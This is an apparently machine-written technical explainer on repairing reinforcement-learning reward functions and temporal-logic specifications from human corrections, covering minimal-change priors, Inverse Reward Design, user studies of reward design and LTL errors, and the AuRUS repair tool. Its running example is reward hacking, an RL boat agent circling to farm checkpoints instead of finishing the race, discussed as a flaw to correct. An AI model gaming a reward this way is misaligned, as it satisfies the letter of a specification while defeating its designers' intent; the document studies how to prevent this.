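# Keeping close to the designer's draft when repairing a reinforcement-learning specification from human feedback

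## What it means to repair a draft by the smallest change

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. Beforehand, a person writes a specification of what counts as success. This can be a reward function, which scores each step the agent takes, or a temporal logic formula, which is true or false of a whole run. Designers often get the specification wrong. The agent then does well according to the specification but badly in the designer's judgment, and someone has to repair the specification.

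Specification repair fixes a designer's specification using evidence about the agent's behaviour. The designer's first version is the *draft*. People watch the agent and supply *corrections* by judging one run better than another, marking a run as bad, or naming an action that would have been better at a given point. A *repair* is a changed version of the draft, chosen to agree with the corrections. Usually many changed versions agree with them, and many methods pick the one closest to the draft. The specification the designer really wants is the *intention*. Choosing the closest version assumes, before any corrections are seen, that the intention is probably close to the draft. This assumption is the *minimal-change prior*.

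### Two ways to write down a task

The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process. In the version that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use, it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount rate γ. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number for each transition, that is, for each move from state s by action a to state s′. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of the trajectory is its discounted total reward:

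$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Everything the designer wants therefore has to get into R.

Suppose a designer wants a boat to finish a race quickly, and drafts a reward that gives 10 for finishing and 1 for each checkpoint the boat passes. (All numbers about this boat are invented.) The course has five checkpoints, three of them close together in a lagoon. The race lasts a fixed time, and the discount factor γ is 1, so later rewards count in full. A boat that goes straight round the course earns 10 + 5 = 15. A boat that circles in the lagoon until time runs out passes a checkpoint 40 times and earns 40. An agent that maximises this reward therefore prefers circling to racing.

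This draft is based on a real case from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players of the video game CoastRunners score by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. Their agent instead found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 percent higher than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) treats the reward for hitting targets as reward shaping, which adds rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn, and warns that shaping can change the optimal policy unless it is "potential-based". A potential-based reward has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. When γ = 1, these rewards sum to zero around any closed loop, so a boat gains nothing from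 them by going in circles.

A formula specifies a task without numbers. It applies to a *trace*, the sequence of facts true at each step of a run. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about time to the ordinary connectives, such as ¬ ("not") and ∧ ("and"). In the traces below, a dash marks a step where no listed fact is true. The last entry repeats forever because standard LTL formulas apply to infinite traces.

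| Formula | True when | True on | False on |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬red ("always") | red is false at every step | –, green, – | –, red, green |
| F green ("eventually") | green is true now or at some later step | –, –, green | –, blue, – |
| X green ("next") | green is true at the next step | –, green, – | green, –, – |
| ¬green U blue ("until") | blue becomes true at some step, and green is false at every step before it | –, blue, green | –, green, blue |

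*Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a robot arm. The draft, F green ∧ G ¬red, requires the arm to reach the green region at some point and never enter the red one. Once a controller exists, the designer decides that the arm should also visit a blue region.

The learning problem for a formula φ is to find a policy that maximises the probability that a trajectory satisfies φ. A true or false at the end of a run gives an agent little to learn from, so Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, turn the formula into a graded score called its robustness. For example, if s is 11 and then 5, the margins for "s < 10" are −1 and 5. "Eventually" takes the largest margin over time, so the run scores 5 on "eventually s < 10". "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "and"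 takes the smaller of its two parts' scores. A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula. The arm's score would be the smaller of two margins, one measured when it is closest to green and the other when it is closest to red.

### Reasons to change a specification

Designers and programs sometimes change a specification because it is impossible to satisfy, rather than because the intention behind it was mistaken. *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) starts with a task that a robot cannot carry out in its environment and looks for the closest task that it can. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues, 2021) does something similar for specifications that no controller can guarantee to meet because its environment can always force a failure. For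 example, an arbiter might have to grant every request eventually but grant nothing while the resource is locked.

Other specifications can be satisfied but are too coarse to learn from. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a system that refines a specification when the agent's probability of success stays below a threshold. AutoSpec finds the part of the task where learning stalls and tightens that part of the specification, for instance by removing a trap state from an intermediate region.

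Both kinds of trouble can be detected without asking the designer, because a solver can establish that no controller exists and a training run can measure a success rate. The boat's draft passes both tests, since a boat can collect the reward and an agent can learn to collect it very well. But the designer wants something else, and only a person can supply that fact because neither the draft nor the environment contains it.

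AutoSpec shows the limits of refining a specification without human feedback. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every trajectory that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. The formula the arm's designer wants, F green ∧ G ¬red ∧ F blue, is such a refinement of her draft, but no amount of exploration would lead a program to add F blue. And if a draft wrongly forbids some behaviour, every such refinement forbids it too. Still, research on impossible specifications already provides definitions of "closest" and algorithms for computing it, and repair from feedback can use both.

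### The repair problem in two forms

Write φ₀ for the draft, D for the set of corrections and d for the *distance*, the measure by which a repair counts as close to the draft or far from it. The constraint form of the problem treats every correction as binding:

$$\min_{\varphi}\; d(\varphi,\varphi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi\ \text{agrees with every correction in } D$$

Zhang and colleagues repair the arm's formula this way. The designer labels some traces good and some bad. Their tool, ATLAS, searches the formulas that are true on all the good traces and false on all the bad ones for one that keeps as much of the old formula as possible, favoring shorter formulas when there is a tie. It returns F green ∧ G ¬red ∧ F blue.

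The penalty form lets a repair leave some corrections unmet, at a price. For a draft reward r₀ it reads:

$$\min_{r}\; \text{misfit}(r;D)+\lambda\, d(r,r_0)$$

Here misfit measures how badly the reward r accounts for the corrections, and λ weights distance from the draft against misfit. With a large λ, the repair stays near the draft until many corrections accumulate. The draft matters less as λ shrinks, and when λ is close to zero it serves mainly to select among rewards that fit the corrections about equally well. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use a version of this form in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They write the repaired reward as r₀ + g, where g is the *correction term*, and penalise g on selected trajectories.

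If two people label the same trace differently, the constraint form has no solution, whereas the penalty form finds a compromise. If the evidence is good and the draft is far off, the constraint form changes the draft as much as the corrections require, but the penalty form may change it too little because it also penalizes distance from the draft. λ also has a probabilistic interpretation. When misfit is minus the log-probability of the corrections, the penalty form picks the most probable reward given the corrections, under a prior proportional to exp(−λd). This is the minimal-change prior written as a formula, and a designer who uses it assumes a specific rate at which larger mistakes become less likely.

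### What a preference reveals

Misfit depends on a model of how people answer. For preferences between two trajectories the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their returns:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

When two options have equal returns, the probability of a person choosing either one is 0.5. The probability of choosing the option with the higher return is 0.73 when the returns differ by 1 and 0.95 when they differ by 3, so under this model, mistakes are most likely when the returns are close. The misfit of an answer is the negative natural logarithm of its probability.

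Somebody watches the straight run and the circling run and prefers the straight one. Under the draft, the straight run scores 25 lower than the circling run, so this preference has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ and a misfit of about 25. The draft has to change, and the table compares three of the many possible changes. It also includes a run that nobody has judged, in which the boat circles for a while, passes 28 checkpoints in all, and then finishes.

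| Reward | Straight run | Circling only | Circling, then finishing | P(straight preferred to circling only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 15 | 40 | 38 | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| Finish pays 36 | 41 | 40 | 64 | 0.73 |
| Checkpoint pays 0.25 | 11.25 | 10 | 17 | 0.78 |
| Each checkpoint pays once | 15 | 3 | 15 | above 0.99 |

All three repairs are consistent with the one correction. Two of them make circling and then finishing the best of the three runs, which the designer almost certainly did not intend. The last removes the incentive to circle, but it needs a state that records which checkpoints the boat has passed, and it rewards fast and slow finishes equally. If distance means the largest change to any single reward, the cut from 1 to 0.25 is the closest of the three to the draft, but it does not stop the boat from circling.

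Under the Bradley–Terry model, the misfit never reaches zero, however large the preferred run's lead. With one clean preference and no penalty, a fitting procedure could therefore widen the gap between the two runs forever. In the penalty form, λ prevents this.

More comparisons narrow the choice of reward but do not settle it. Skalse and colleagues prove that even an error-free ranking of all trajectories cannot distinguish a reward from a positive multiple of it, from certain potential-based reshapings of it, or from a reward that differs only on transitions the agent can never reach. These differences do not affect which policy is best in the same environment. In stochastic environments, though, an error-free ranking can also leave ambiguity that does affect which policy is best, because it gives the order of the returns but not their size. Skalse and colleagues leave open how much a small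 set of comparisons can determine, and repair normally has only a handful of corrections to work from.

Formulas have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that moves among regions A, B and a dangerous region R, with one good trace (A, then B forever) and one bad trace (B, then R forever). The formula A ∧ X G B accepts the good trace and rejects the bad one. But it requires the robot to start in A and then stay in B forever, while the developer only wanted it not to get stuck in R.

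### Repair, learning from scratch, and two ways to fail

That robot's learner had no draft, so it had to fill the gaps in the evidence another way, typically by favoring short formulas. Suppose the arm's designer supplies one good trace, (–, blue, green), and one bad one, (–, green, green). A learner that starts without a draft and favors short formulas can return F blue. This formula omits the green region, and it also omits the ban on red because neither trace goes near red. A repair keeps G ¬red because no correction contradicts it.

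Any reward equals the draft plus some g, so repair can reach every reward that learning from scratch can. The difference is that repair keeps the draft's reward where the corrections are uninformative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue for repair because learning a reward from scratch typically takes a large set of human preferences, while a draft that produces terrible behaviour may be wrong on only a few transitions. In 2016, OpenAI similarly guessed that a very small amount of feedback might have been enough to stop the boat from circling.

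A repair that keeps the draft by default can leave a *kept error*, a mistake in the draft that survives because no correction forced its removal. For example, with checkpoints cut to 0.25, the boat still earns more by circling before it finishes. G ¬red survived in the arm's formula for the same reason, so a method that uses only the corrections cannot distinguish the two cases.

An *over-edit* is the opposite failure, a change that fits the corrections but departs from the designer's intention on other behaviour. Given the arm's two traces, a program could add ¬green U blue to the draft instead of F blue. The result fits both traces but also forbids the arm from reaching green before blue, an order the designer never cared about. Staying close to the draft gives little protection here, because the wrong addition is only two symbols longer than the right one.

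## Judging whether the draft is good evidence of the intention

Staying close to the draft helps only if designers' mistakes are mostly close ones. That is a factual claim about designers, and Bayes' rule shows where it enters:

$$P(\text{intention}\mid\text{draft, corrections})\;\propto\;P(\text{corrections}\mid\text{intention})\cdot P(\text{draft}\mid\text{intention})\cdot P(\text{intention})$$

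The left side is the probability that a candidate specification is the intention, given everything people have supplied, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(corrections | intention) models how people answer, for example with the Bradley–Terry model. P(draft | intention) is the probability that a designer who wanted this specification would have written this draft. P(intention) is how common such a task is before anyone writes anything.

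The product is valid only if the draft and the corrections are independent given the intention, and often they aren't quite. A designer who forgot the red region when she wrote her formula may forget it again when she labels traces, and then both pieces of evidence contain the same mistake.

The penalty form uses λd in place of −ln P(draft | intention) and treats every intention as equally likely beforehand. Choosing a distance d therefore means adopting a theory of drafting errors in which an error's probability depends only on its size.

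### When the larger edit is the likelier one

Suppose the robot arm's designer drafts F green ∧ F blue, then labels the trace (–, blue, green) good and (–, green, blue) bad. Two repairs fit both labels. Suppose also that, in the past, designers left out an ordering requirement in 10% of drafts and mistyped a symbol in 1%. (These rates are invented.)

| Repair | Error it attributes to the designer | Change in symbols | Chance of the error | −ln of that chance |
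|---|---|---|---|---|
| F green ∧ F blue ∧ (¬green U blue) | She left out the order | 5 added | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| F green ∧ X blue | She typed F instead of X | 1 replaced | 0.01 | 4.6 |

Other things equal, adding the missing clause is ten times as likely to be the right repair as fixing the one-symbol typo, which gives it a probability of 91% if these are the only candidates. A distance that counts symbols favors the typo fix at every positive λ, so tuning λ can't correct the ranking. To match the error rates, the distance from the draft to the version with the added clause would have to be half the distance to the version with the typo fixed.

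"Other things equal" includes P(intention), the prior probability of each intention. If tasks that need blue at the next step were ten times as common as tasks that need blue before green, the two repairs would be equally probable. But the 1% is the combined chance of every possible typo, so the chance of this particular one is lower.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes two ways in which a reward can be wrong. Each feature's weight may have some independent chance of being corrupted, or the trade-offs between features may be off. If weights are corrupted independently, and a corrupted weight is equally likely to take any value in its range, the right distance is the number of weights that changed, regardless of how far each one moved. One weight wrong by 100 is then a more likely error than three weights each wrong by 1,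 whereas a distance that adds up the sizes of the changes ranks them the other way round.

### Inverse Reward Design

Designers usually arrive at a reward by repeatedly trying one, watching the agent and changing the weights. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, derive P(draft | intention) from this habit. They assume that the more a designer values the behaviour a draft produces in the environment where she is working, the more likely she is to choose that draft.

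Their rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Write w for the intended weights, w₀ for the draft's weights and M for the training environment. Let f₀ be the feature totals that the agent collects on average in M when it follows the draft. Then:

$$P(w_0\mid w,M)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}f_0)}{Z(w)}$$

The product w⊤f₀ is the return of the draft's behaviour, scored with the intended reward. A larger β means a more skilful designer. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the drafts the designer could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The definition in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) treats this set of drafts as known, which in practice is an assumption.

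The draft's weights enter this formula only through f₀, that is, through behaviour. In an invented example, a robot has to reach a target, and the training map offers a route of six dirt steps and a route of four grass steps. The draft gives −1 for a dirt step and −3 for a grass step, so the robot takes the dirt route. It gives 0 for a lava step because the map has no lava and the designer never thought of it. The example assumes that β is 1 and that equally many possible drafts lead down each route.

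| Candidate intention | Return of dirt route | Return of grass route | Chance of a draft that leads to the dirt route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the draft | −6 | −12 | 0.998 |
| Lava is −3, the rest as in the draft | −6 | −12 | 0.998 |
| Grass is 0, the rest as in the draft | −6 | 0 | 0.002 |

No route in the training map touches lava, so the weight on lava makes no difference there and the draft gives no evidence of what the designer thinks about lava. The draft is strong evidence about grass, though, because a designer who didn't mind grass would probably have rejected a robot that took the long way round to avoid it.

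Now the designer watches two runs on a new map. They differ in a single step, which is on lava in one run and on grass in the other, and she prefers the run over grass. The draft scores the lava run 3 higher, so it needs repair. If each unit of change to a weight adds a penalty of 0.5, the lowest total comes from 3 units of change, and lowering lava from 0 to −3 gives the same total as raising grass from −3 to 0. But raising grass would undo the one thing the designer had tested. Under the likelihood above, lowering lava is about 400 times more likely to be right.

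Inverse Reward Design (IRD) therefore implies its own measure of distance between the draft and a candidate intention. For large β, −ln P(draft | intention) is roughly β times the draft's *regret*. Regret is the difference between the best return that any draft could have achieved in the training environment and the return that this draft's behaviour achieves there, both scored under the candidate intention. By this measure, a candidate is close to the draft if the behaviour the designer tested scores near the best achievable return under it, however different its weights are.

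β does a job similar to λ's. Z(w) is very hard to compute, because each possible draft poses its own planning problem. One of the approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrated runs. It amounts to pretending that the designer demonstrated the draft's behaviour β times.

### What happened in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. One robot took the draft literally. Another sampled possible intentions from the IRD distribution and chose the route with the best worst-case score. This caution was necessary because a robot that maximised expected reward would act on the average of the distribution and ignore its spread.

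The cautious robot entered lava less often. It still avoided lava when the researchers removed the lava feature and gave it only 50 raw observation values for each cell. All the robots did much worse when the draft scored the output of a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because such a classifier sometimes labels lava as the target.

Another version had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The designer's tests could not show which sensor she meant to rely on, so the cautious robot headed for a target on which both sensors agreed.

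Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They suggest using the distribution to decide what to ask the designer next, which would bring in corrections where the draft is uninformative.

A more serious limit is that IRD assumes the draft works where the designer tried it. OpenAI's boat circled in the same game it trained on, so anyone who applied IRD to the boat's draft reward would conclude that circling was close to what the designers wanted. The likelihood therefore fits a draft only if its designer has watched the resulting behaviour and accepted it.

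If she hasn't, the draft and the corrections will contradict each other, and multiplying probabilities works badly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues study this problem for two rewards learned from different sources. When the model behind one source is wrong, every candidate is very improbable under at least one of the two, and rescaling the products to sum to 1 is likely to give a meaningless result. They argue for using a broader distribution that keeps both possibilities open. In repair, the warning sign would be that the best candidate is far from the draft and still fits the corrections badly.

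### Separate drafts for separate environments

A designer who tests in several environments often finds that a change which fixes one breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let her write a separate draft wᵢ for each environment Mᵢ instead. They assume that she writes each draft without regard to the others and multiply the IRD likelihoods:

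$$P(w\mid w_1,\dots,w_N)\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(w_i\mid w,M_i)$$

With several drafts, there is no longer a single one to stay close to. The drafts may have quite different weights, and a good candidate gives high reward to the behavior each draft produces in its own environment.

In the first user study, 30 people used sliders to set reward weights for five grid maps, both with one reward for all the maps and with a separate reward for each. In the second, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a table and a vase. On average across the two studies, setting separate rewards took 51.4% less time than setting a single reward, was rated 84.6% higher for ease of use and led to 69.8% less regret in environments that the participants had not seen.

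Part of that gain could have come from the inference rather than the separate drafts. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the single joint reward. This improved the joint reward, but separate drafts still led to significantly lower regret.

In follow-up experiments, separate drafts took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret. They helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two types the trade-off was trivial, and with all five the designer still had to consider every terrain at once. Regret was also lower when few rewards could produce the desired route on a given map, so a draft that works on such a map is better evidence of the designer's intention.

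Designers have an easier task in these studies than in real work. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the route the robot should take, so nobody had to work out what they wanted or notice that something was missing.

### How people miswrite rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly PhD students, design a reward in one-hour sessions. The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

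A reward consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The true score is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Participants knew this goal, and the available algorithms could learn from the true score directly, but 97% of participants wrote a more elaborate reward.

The researchers then computed the best policy for each submitted reward, so that any failure would be due to the reward and not to a weak learning algorithm. 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour when food and water were close together, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

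Two of the failed rewards are worth comparing with a reward from the paper's computer experiments.

| Reward | Sum of changes from the true score | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 1.10 | Correct |
| [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 1.05 | Correct if food is near the water; otherwise the agent stays hungry but not thirsty |
| [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 2.65 | The agent drinks forever |

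The reward in the top row is the true score multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 at every step. Every run lasts 200 steps, so the same policy is best under both. The reward in the middle row fails at half the purpose of the exercise, which is to work in any layout. Yet measured by the sum of changes, it is closer to the true score than the reward in the top row.

The middle reward shows how a draft can pass an easy test. The agent gets 0.5 for each step it is hungry but not thirsty, which it can collect by staying at the water. In the smaller grid, food and water are between three and nine steps apart. The agent has about a 73% chance of still not being thirsty after three steps, but only about 39% after nine. It can't eat while thirsty, so the longer trip often isn't worth making.

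So an error can be small in the text, perhaps one bad number out of four, and still make the behaviour completely wrong. The errors also follow a pattern. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose numbers by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Ranking states leads people to reward pleasant intermediate states, much as the boat's score rewarded targets. Some repair methods assume that a draft's rewards can only be too high, which suits this mistake. But the reward in the bottom row is also too low for being fed and thirsty, giving −0.35 where the true score is 1.

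Booth and colleagues take their results as support for IRD, since many drafts worked in some layouts but not in others. I think the support is partial, because five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easiest layout. What a designer sees also depends on her learning algorithm. One reward, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], earned a cumulative true score of 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. A designer who watched only one of those agents would learn little about the policy her reward favors. The study covers a single gridworld, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks, but trial and error is common. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had used it for their latest reward.

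### How people miswrite formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people to translate single English sentences into LTL. After an exploratory round, they tested three groups in turn. The error rate was 47% for 57 students, 28% for 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 47% for 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

The most common mistake in every group was leaving out "always". People wrote a condition that applied only to the first step and assumed it would hold throughout. In the arm's formula, this mistake would turn G ¬red into ¬red, which lets the arm enter the red region at any time after the first step.

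The table gives this mistake and two others from the same data, with → for "if … then".

| Sentence | What someone wrote | Correct formula | Effect of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever red is on, it is off in the next state and on again in the one after | red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red) | G (red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)) | Only the first three steps matter |
| Red is on in exactly one state | F (red ∧ X G ¬red) | ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red) | Red may flash many times before it stops |
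| Red is on in exactly one state | ¬red U (red ∧ G ¬red) | ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red) | No trace satisfies the formula |

All three are local slips in the text, so a repair that looks for the nearest formula has a fair chance of finding the right one. But each slip substantially changes which behaviour the formula allows. One missing X rules out every possible run, and one missing G permits almost anything after the third step.

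The mistakes also follow patterns. Gordon (2025), in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, re-examined the researchers' answers and those of the 11 students. He could connect 12 of the researchers' 15 mistakes, and 12 of the students' 25, to known features of English. For example, "The door will open when you approach" can describe one occasion or a standing rule, and "and" often means "and then". Gordon classified the answers by himself, and he acknowledges that some mistakes may have been plain slips. Still, a distance that weights every symbol equally ignores these patterns. Adding a missing G should add less to the distance than most other one-symbol edits.

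Experience reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reports five surveys with over 3,000 answers, some of them about a version of LTL for runs that end. Students on a temporal logic course made errors in 21% of the formulas they wrote one year and 25% the next. Researchers at a specialist symposium made errors in 34%. Students new to the logic made errors in 66%, then 63% after a lecture. The groups answered somewhat different questions, so their rates aren't strictly comparable.

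Neither set of surveys shows which errors remain in a working system, because participants translated isolated sentences without a robot to watch. A designer who trains an agent on a formula that no trace satisfies will soon notice the mistake, but she may not notice a missing "always" for as long as the agent happens to behave well. The errors left in a tested draft are probably those that her tests could not reveal, as IRD also assumes.

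### What to check before trusting a draft

The author's experience matters, but so does how she wrote the specification. IRD's reasoning applies only if she watched a trained agent and approved of what it did, rather than writing the specification and handing it over. For a reward, it helps to ask whether she chose the numbers by ranking states. For a formula, it is better to show her traces than to ask her to reread it. In the 2024 surveys, the symposium researchers wrote 34% of formulas incorrectly but wrongly answered only 8% of the questions about whether a given trace satisfied a given formula.

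The record of the designer's tests shows which parts of the draft are good evidence of her intention. A practitioner can list the features or predicates and check which varied across the runs she saw. If a feature had the same total in every run, its weight went untested. If two features always rose and fell together, she tested only their combined effect. These gaps may not matter much if the repaired agent will work in the same environment, since any reward that produces the right behaviour will do. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that rewards that produced the same behaviour in the old environment can lead to different behaviour in a new one.

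It also matters whether a term is missing or only has the wrong weight. A designer who forgets lava leaves its weight at zero whether the right value is −3 or −300. If she forgets such things 10% of the time, the penalty for correcting the omission should be 2.3 (−ln 0.1) in both cases. A penalty of 0.5 per unit of change would instead come to 1.5 for the first and 150 for the second. The practical remedy is to ask her which zeros she chose on purpose, and to let repairs change the others with little penalty. How heavily the rest of the draft should count is a separate question.

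The last check is whether the draft's vocabulary can express the intention. A repair that only adjusts weights can't penalise lava if the agent's observations don't distinguish lava from dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain encoded as red, green and blue values, where probably no weighted sum of the three would express what the designer wants. The boat repair that rewards each checkpoint only once has the same problem. In Bayesian terms, P(intention) is zero for anything outside the vocabulary, so more corrections will only identify the best of the wrong specifications. Someone has to add the missing feature or predicate before the search for a nearby repair begins.

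## Choosing a distance between formulas

Which formula is closest to a draft depends on whether a method compares the formulas' text or their behaviour, meaning the traces that satisfy them. The two comparisons often give different results. For example, adding a single ¬ in front of G ¬red, the robot arm's ban on the red region, turns it into its opposite. The formula ¬F red ("red is not true now or at any later step") is written differently from G ¬red, but exactly the same traces satisfy both.

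### Shared text and shared traces

AuRUS, the tool that Brizzio and colleagues built to repair specifications that no controller can guarantee to meet, scores candidates on both text and behaviour. For text, it looks at subformulas, which are the smaller formulas inside a formula together with the formula itself. If SF(φ) is the set of subformulas of φ, the syntactic similarity between a draft φ₀ and a candidate φ is:

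$$\text{synSim}(\varphi_0,\varphi)=\frac12\left(\frac{|SF(\varphi_0)\cap SF(\varphi)|}{|SF(\varphi_0)|}+\frac{|SF(\varphi_0)\cap SF(\varphi)|}{|SF(\varphi)|}\right)$$

The first fraction is the share of the draft that survives in the candidate, and the second is the share of the candidate that comes from the draft. Semantic similarity has the same shape but counts traces. Many formulas accept infinitely many traces, so AuRUS counts only up to a bound of k steps. With #(φ, k) for that count:

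$$\text{semSim}(\varphi_0,\varphi)=\frac12\left(\frac{\#(\varphi_0\wedge\varphi,\,k)}{\#(\varphi_0,\,k)}+\frac{\#(\varphi_0\wedge\varphi,\,k)}{\#(\varphi,\,k)}\right)$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and 1 minus either score can serve as a distance.

The draft G ¬red has three subformulas: G ¬red, ¬red and red. Its negation, ¬G ¬red, has the same three plus itself. Their syntactic similarity is therefore high, at 0.5(3/3 + 3/4) = 0.875. But no trace satisfies both formulas, so their semantic similarity is 0.

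The table adds four more edits, including the previous section's two competing repairs for an arm that should reach blue before green. The semantic scores are for runs of 20 steps. They cover only the facts that appear in the formulas, under the assumption that at most one fact is true at each step.

| Draft | Candidate | Symbols changed | Syntactic similarity | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
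| G ¬red | ¬G ¬red | 1 | 0.88 | 0 |
| G ¬red | ¬F red | 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| ¬red | G ¬red | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| F green ∧ F blue | F green ∧ F blue ∧ (¬green U blue) | 5 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| F green ∧ F blue | F green ∧ X blue | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

By a count of changed symbols, the last candidate is closer to the draft than the one above it, even though the missing clause was the more likely mistake under the invented error rates. Both of AuRUS's scores reverse that order. Adding a clause with ∧ leaves every old subformula intact, whereas changing a symbol deep inside a formula changes every subformula that contains it. A distance based on shared subformulas therefore suits designers who forget requirements more often than they mistype operators.

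Semantic similarity does worse on the middle row, which restores a missing "always", the most common mistake in the surveys by Greenman and colleagues. The draft ¬red accepts 524,288 traces of 20 steps and the correct formula accepts one, so the right repair looks like a drastic change. The score doesn't fall below 0.50 because every trace the repair accepts also satisfies the draft, which makes the second fraction 1. For the same reason, any satisfiable repair that only removes traces scores at least 0.5, even if it leaves a single trace. A repair that replaces half of the draft's traces with an equal number of new ones also scores 0.5.

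Exact counting quickly becomes too slow, so AuRUS estimates the count instead. It builds an automaton, a machine that reads a trace step by step and moves between states, and counts the paths of length k that end in an accepting state. For G (p → X q) and four steps, the estimate is 108 and the exact count is 351. The exact count is higher because it covers traces with a finite beginning and a repeating loop, and one beginning can lead into several loops.

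To check the estimates, Brizzio and colleagues took ten sets of 50 random formulas and ranked the formulas in each set by their number of traces, with k = 10. The estimated ranking matched the exact one in nine sets and misplaced two formulas in the tenth. Estimation took about 2 seconds per set, while exact counting took roughly 6,000. But semantic similarity is a ratio of two counts, and correct rankings don't show that the estimated ratios are accurate.

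### How AuRUS searches

AuRUS runs a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidates, changes and recombines them at random, and carries the best ones into the next round. Each candidate consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must meet if the assumptions hold. The initial candidates are copies of the draft with an extra assumption, such as that some input is true again and again. The search then moves pieces of one candidate into another, or replaces individual facts and operators.

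The score that decides which candidates survive is:

$$f(\varphi)=\alpha\cdot\text{status}(\varphi)+\beta\cdot\text{synSim}(\varphi_0,\varphi)+\gamma\cdot\text{semSim}(\varphi_0,\varphi)$$

Status is 1 if some controller can guarantee the specification, and 0.5 if the specification is satisfiable but no controller can guarantee it. It is 0.2 or less if the assumptions and guarantees contradict each other or themselves.

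With the weights that worked best (α = 0.7, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2), this behaves like the constraint form of the repair problem, although it looks like the penalty form. A realisable candidate scores at least 0.7, however little it resembles the draft, while a satisfiable but unrealisable one scores at most 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65, even if it is identical to the draft. Every realisable candidate therefore ranks above every unrealisable one, and closeness to the draft only affects the ranking within each group.

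Brizzio and colleagues describe two repairs that people had already proposed for the arbiter that must grant every request, but never while the resource is locked. One assumes that the resource becomes available again and again. The other drops the rule about the lock and only forbids granting both processes access at once. AuRUS can produce both repairs, but only the second lets the arbiter grant access to a locked resource, and a domain expert has to decide whether that is acceptable.

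The second repair also shows how strongly semantic similarity depends on k. The guarantee that changes involves three facts (the resource is available, process 1 has access, process 2 has access), which allow eight combinations at each step. The old rule permits five of them and the new rule permits six, with four in common. For this guarantee alone, the similarity over one step is 0.5(4/5 + 4/6) = 0.73. Over 20 steps, the bound used in the experiments, the fractions become (4/5)²⁰ and (4/6)²⁰, and the similarity drops to 0.006. A moderate change to an "always" rule looks very large just because the runs are long.

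### What the AuRUS experiments measured

Brizzio and colleagues tested AuRUS on 26 unrealisable specifications: 5 from earlier papers, 13 from a competition for tools that build controllers, and 8 that students wrote. They ran it ten times on each, stopping at 1,000 candidates or two hours. Every run found at least one realisable repair, and most specifications had hundreds, such as the arbiter, which had 467 on average.

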